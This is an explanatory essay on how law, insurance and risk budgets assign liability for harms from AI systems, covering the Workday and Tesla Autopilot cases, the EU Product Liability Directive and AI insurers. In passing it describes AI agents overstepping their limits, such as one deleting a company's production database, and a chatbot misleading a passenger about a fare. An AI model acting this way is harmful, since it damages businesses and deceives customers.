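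The case is still at an early stage despite its age. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday, a California company, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings let the claims go ahead but do not establish that the software discriminated.

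A verdict on Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, shows how a court may divide responsibility between a company and the person supervising its system. In 2019 a driver in Florida reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The car hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. It also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant, so Tesla's total came to about $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

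The jury put most of the blame on the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. This reduced Tesla's share of the compensation, but Tesla was still liable. A company that relies on a person to approve an agent's actions should not expect the approval to protect it completely either, especially if it knows that people approve almost everything.

Who bears the losses caused by business agents is more likely to depend on contracts. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. If the client accepts such a term and the courts enforce it, the bank has less financial reason to prevent those losses.

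### When liability is too weak

In the earlier example, the safeguard costs $5,000 and prevents $8,000 of harm. Suppose the company expects to pay for only one harm in five. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the company $1,600, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, buying the safeguard would remove all of the company's liability, but that would save only $2,000, which is still less than the safeguard costs. The company would buy the safeguard only if it expected to pay for at least half of the harms under negligence, or at least 62.5% under strict liability.

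There are several reasons why a company may not pay:

- The victim may not know about the harm. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software misread their work history.
- The loss may be too small to pursue. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02. If one misled customer in 50 did the same, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$16 on average.
- The victim may be unable to prove what went wrong, because the company holds the logs and the model.
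- A contract may leave the loss with the customer.
- The company may not have the money.

Shavell calls companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause "judgment proof". A company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. The problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes due care is not liable at all.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes a cap on what a company pays from a proportional reduction. The difference matters for the choice of safeguards. Suppose one strictly liable company pays for only one harm in five, while another always has to pay but has only $200,000. Both save $1,600 from the safeguard above. Separate access keys would instead leave the chance of a failure at 1% but halve the damage to $500,000, preventing an average of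 $5,000 of harm. The first company would save $1,000 from them. The second would save nothing, because a claim of either $500,000 or $1 million would take all of its $200,000.

A start-up with little money may therefore have no financial reason to limit the reach of a disaster, even though limiting its reach is often the best available safeguard when nobody can estimate how likely the disaster is. Any company that sets a risk budget should count the harm itself, including harm to others, rather than the damages it expects to pay.

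### When fear of lawsuits is too strong

A different safeguard that costs $15,000 and prevents the same $8,000 of harm isn't worth buying. But a company that expects each $1 million harm to cost it $3 million, after legal fees, lost sales and punitive damages, would buy it to avoid $24,000 in losses. Even without these extra costs, a company that is afraid of large losses may take too much care. Shavell notes that strictly liable parties who dislike risk would presumably take more care than is efficient.

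Punitive damages can sometimes correct liability that is too weak. If a company pays for only one harm in five, making it pay five times the damage for that one restores the $8,000 saving from the original safeguard. This works only if the multiplier matches the share of harms that escape payment. Juries usually choose the amount to punish bad conduct, so there is no reason to expect a match.

A company may also withdraw a useful system. If a hospital removes its translation aid, nobody can sue over the aid's mistranslations. But some patients may then have no interpreter, and they are unlikely to sue over a tool they were never offered. Liability therefore makes the hospital pay for harms the tool causes without rewarding it for most of the harms the tool prevents.

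A serious injury has an identifiable victim and attracts lawyers and publicity, while 10,000 customers who lose $20 each may file no claims. A company that considers only legal costs when deciding how to improve its chatbot will probably spend too much on preventing some dramatic failures and too little on fixing everyday mistakes.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU is making some claims easier to win. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, explicitly counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries from defects, even if the manufacturer was careful. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging a product meant to prevent damage, such as emergency braking,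 courts must consider any failure to prevent that damage.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A mistranslation injures a patient | Yes, if the tool was defective |
| Defective braking software injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A faulty app destroys someone's family photos | Yes, because the data is private |
| A chatbot misleads a passenger about a fare | No, because only money is lost |
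| Screening software wrongly rejects an applicant | Not for the lost job alone |
| An agent deletes a company's production database | No, because only people can be victims and business data is excluded |

Other laws may still give the last three victims a claim. For injuries, though, the directive covers some dangers that the AI Act's risk classes leave out. The translation aid is probably not high-risk under the Act, but its manufacturer can be strictly liable if a defect injures a patient. A hospital that builds the aid for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that using someone else's software does not make a company a manufacturer.

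The directive addresses several of the reasons why companies escape payment. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court will presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the required evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
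- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract, and it remains responsible for failing to provide safety updates while it controls the software. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

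The rules also treat shared blame differently from the Florida verdict. If a defect and a driver's mistake together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the pedestrian because the driver was also at fault. It can be liable for the whole loss and may then try to recover part of it from others. The same applies if an attacker exploits a defect in an AI system. Victims therefore do not have to work out how the maker of a model, the builder of an agent and the company using it should divide the compensation.

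Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are behind. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished as of the summer. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had taken no public steps. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Januschewsky found that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country adopts it, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

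The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, which could have helped people whose losses the product rules exclude. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a rejected applicant in Europe must rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

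### What insurers do

A company can pay an insurer to take over part of its liability, but many ordinary policies were written before anyone considered AI, and insurers have begun to add exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, in some professional and management policies. A company with an AI system should therefore check that its existing insurance still covers that system. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product, cyber and technology policies against the new European rules for the same reason.

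Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a system before covering losses from its underperformance. The start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which requires audits and tests. These insurers require safeguards as a condition of cover, much as a fire insurer might require sprinklers.

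Whether insurance makes a company more careful depends on how well the insurer can observe the company's care. In Shavell's model, if the insurer can observe care and adjust the premium, companies that buy insurance buy full cover and take efficient care. If it can't, they get only partial cover and generally take too little care, because someone else pays for much of the harm. An insurer can easily verify that a company keeps its backups under a separate account. It is harder to tell whether the staff who approve an agent's actions read the requests, but the insurer could ask how many deliberately planted bad actions they catch.

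Companies with little money are also the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. If a company with $30,000 buys cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. A government could require insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their level of care and less careful when insurers can't. Requiring insurance may also keep small companies out of worthwhile activities.

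An insurance premium is hard to interpret as an independent estimate of risk. Suppose an insurer charges $30,000 a year for $1 million of cover and spends 60% of its premiums on claims. It would expect to pay $18,000, which implies a 1.8% chance of a full claim. If it had doubled the price because it had no data, the expected claims would be only $9,000. If only one harm in five leads to a claim, $18,000 in claims would mean $90,000 of harm. The same premium is therefore consistent with expected harm between $9,000 and $90,000.

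Part of the premium may also cover the chance that one faulty model causes thousands of claims at once. That part is a poor guide to the risk from a particular customer's system. Differences between quotes are more useful. If an insurer offers $6,000 off for separate backups, it probably expects them to prevent claims worth a good part of that amount, and the company can compare this estimate with the price of the backups. If several insurers refuse to cover an agent that can make large payments, the company should at least find out why before it accepts the whole risk itself.

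### A risk budget as evidence in court

A company that writes down how much harm it will accept may later have to show that document to a jury. The usual cautionary example is the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. After a crash killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* The judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

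People often connect the case with a Ford memo that compared the cost and benefit of preventing fuel leaks:

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the vehicles | 12.5 million × $11 | $137.5 million |
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |

The benefits came to only $49.5 million, so Ford had no duty to make the change under the Hand formula. But that result depended on the dollar value assigned to a life, and above about $690,000 per death, the change would have been worth making.

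The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the popular account is wrong. Ford wrote the memo for a regulator about fuel leaks in rollovers, and it covered vehicles from the whole American industry. The *Grimshaw* jury never saw it. Other evidence showed that Ford's managers knew of the tank's weakness and of cheap ways to reduce it. The memo's reputation is therefore good evidence of how the public reacts to a cost-benefit analysis, but not of how juries react.

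The economist Kip Viscusi tested the question directly in experiments published in 2000. He gave people eligible for jury service descriptions of a car company that had declined to fix a dangerous fault. They tended to punish the company more severely if it had analysed the costs and benefits. Placing a higher value on each life tended to raise the award, perhaps because jurors took the number as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. The cases were short and hypothetical, with no lawyers or trial, and a judge can reduce an excessive award, as in *Grimshaw*. But the results suggest that using a higher value for each life would not have helped Ford.

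Having no analysis is also a legal risk, because a company that never considered an obvious danger can look more careless than one that considered it and chose badly. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

Hiding the analysis is worse still, because under the Product Liability Directive a company that withholds evidence it must disclose faces a presumption that its product is defective. Reed Smith warns that companies may even have to disclose messages from their own lawyers, which are not privileged in many EU countries.

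A risk budget stating that the company will accept two deaths a year because compensation is cheaper than a repair would deservedly damage the company's case in any court. A better budget would set a hard limit on serious injury, separate from the budget for refunds and lost time, and record which safeguards the company considered and why it rejected any of them. The company then has to act on the document, because a jury will probably be least forgiving if the company knew it had exceeded its own limit and carried on.
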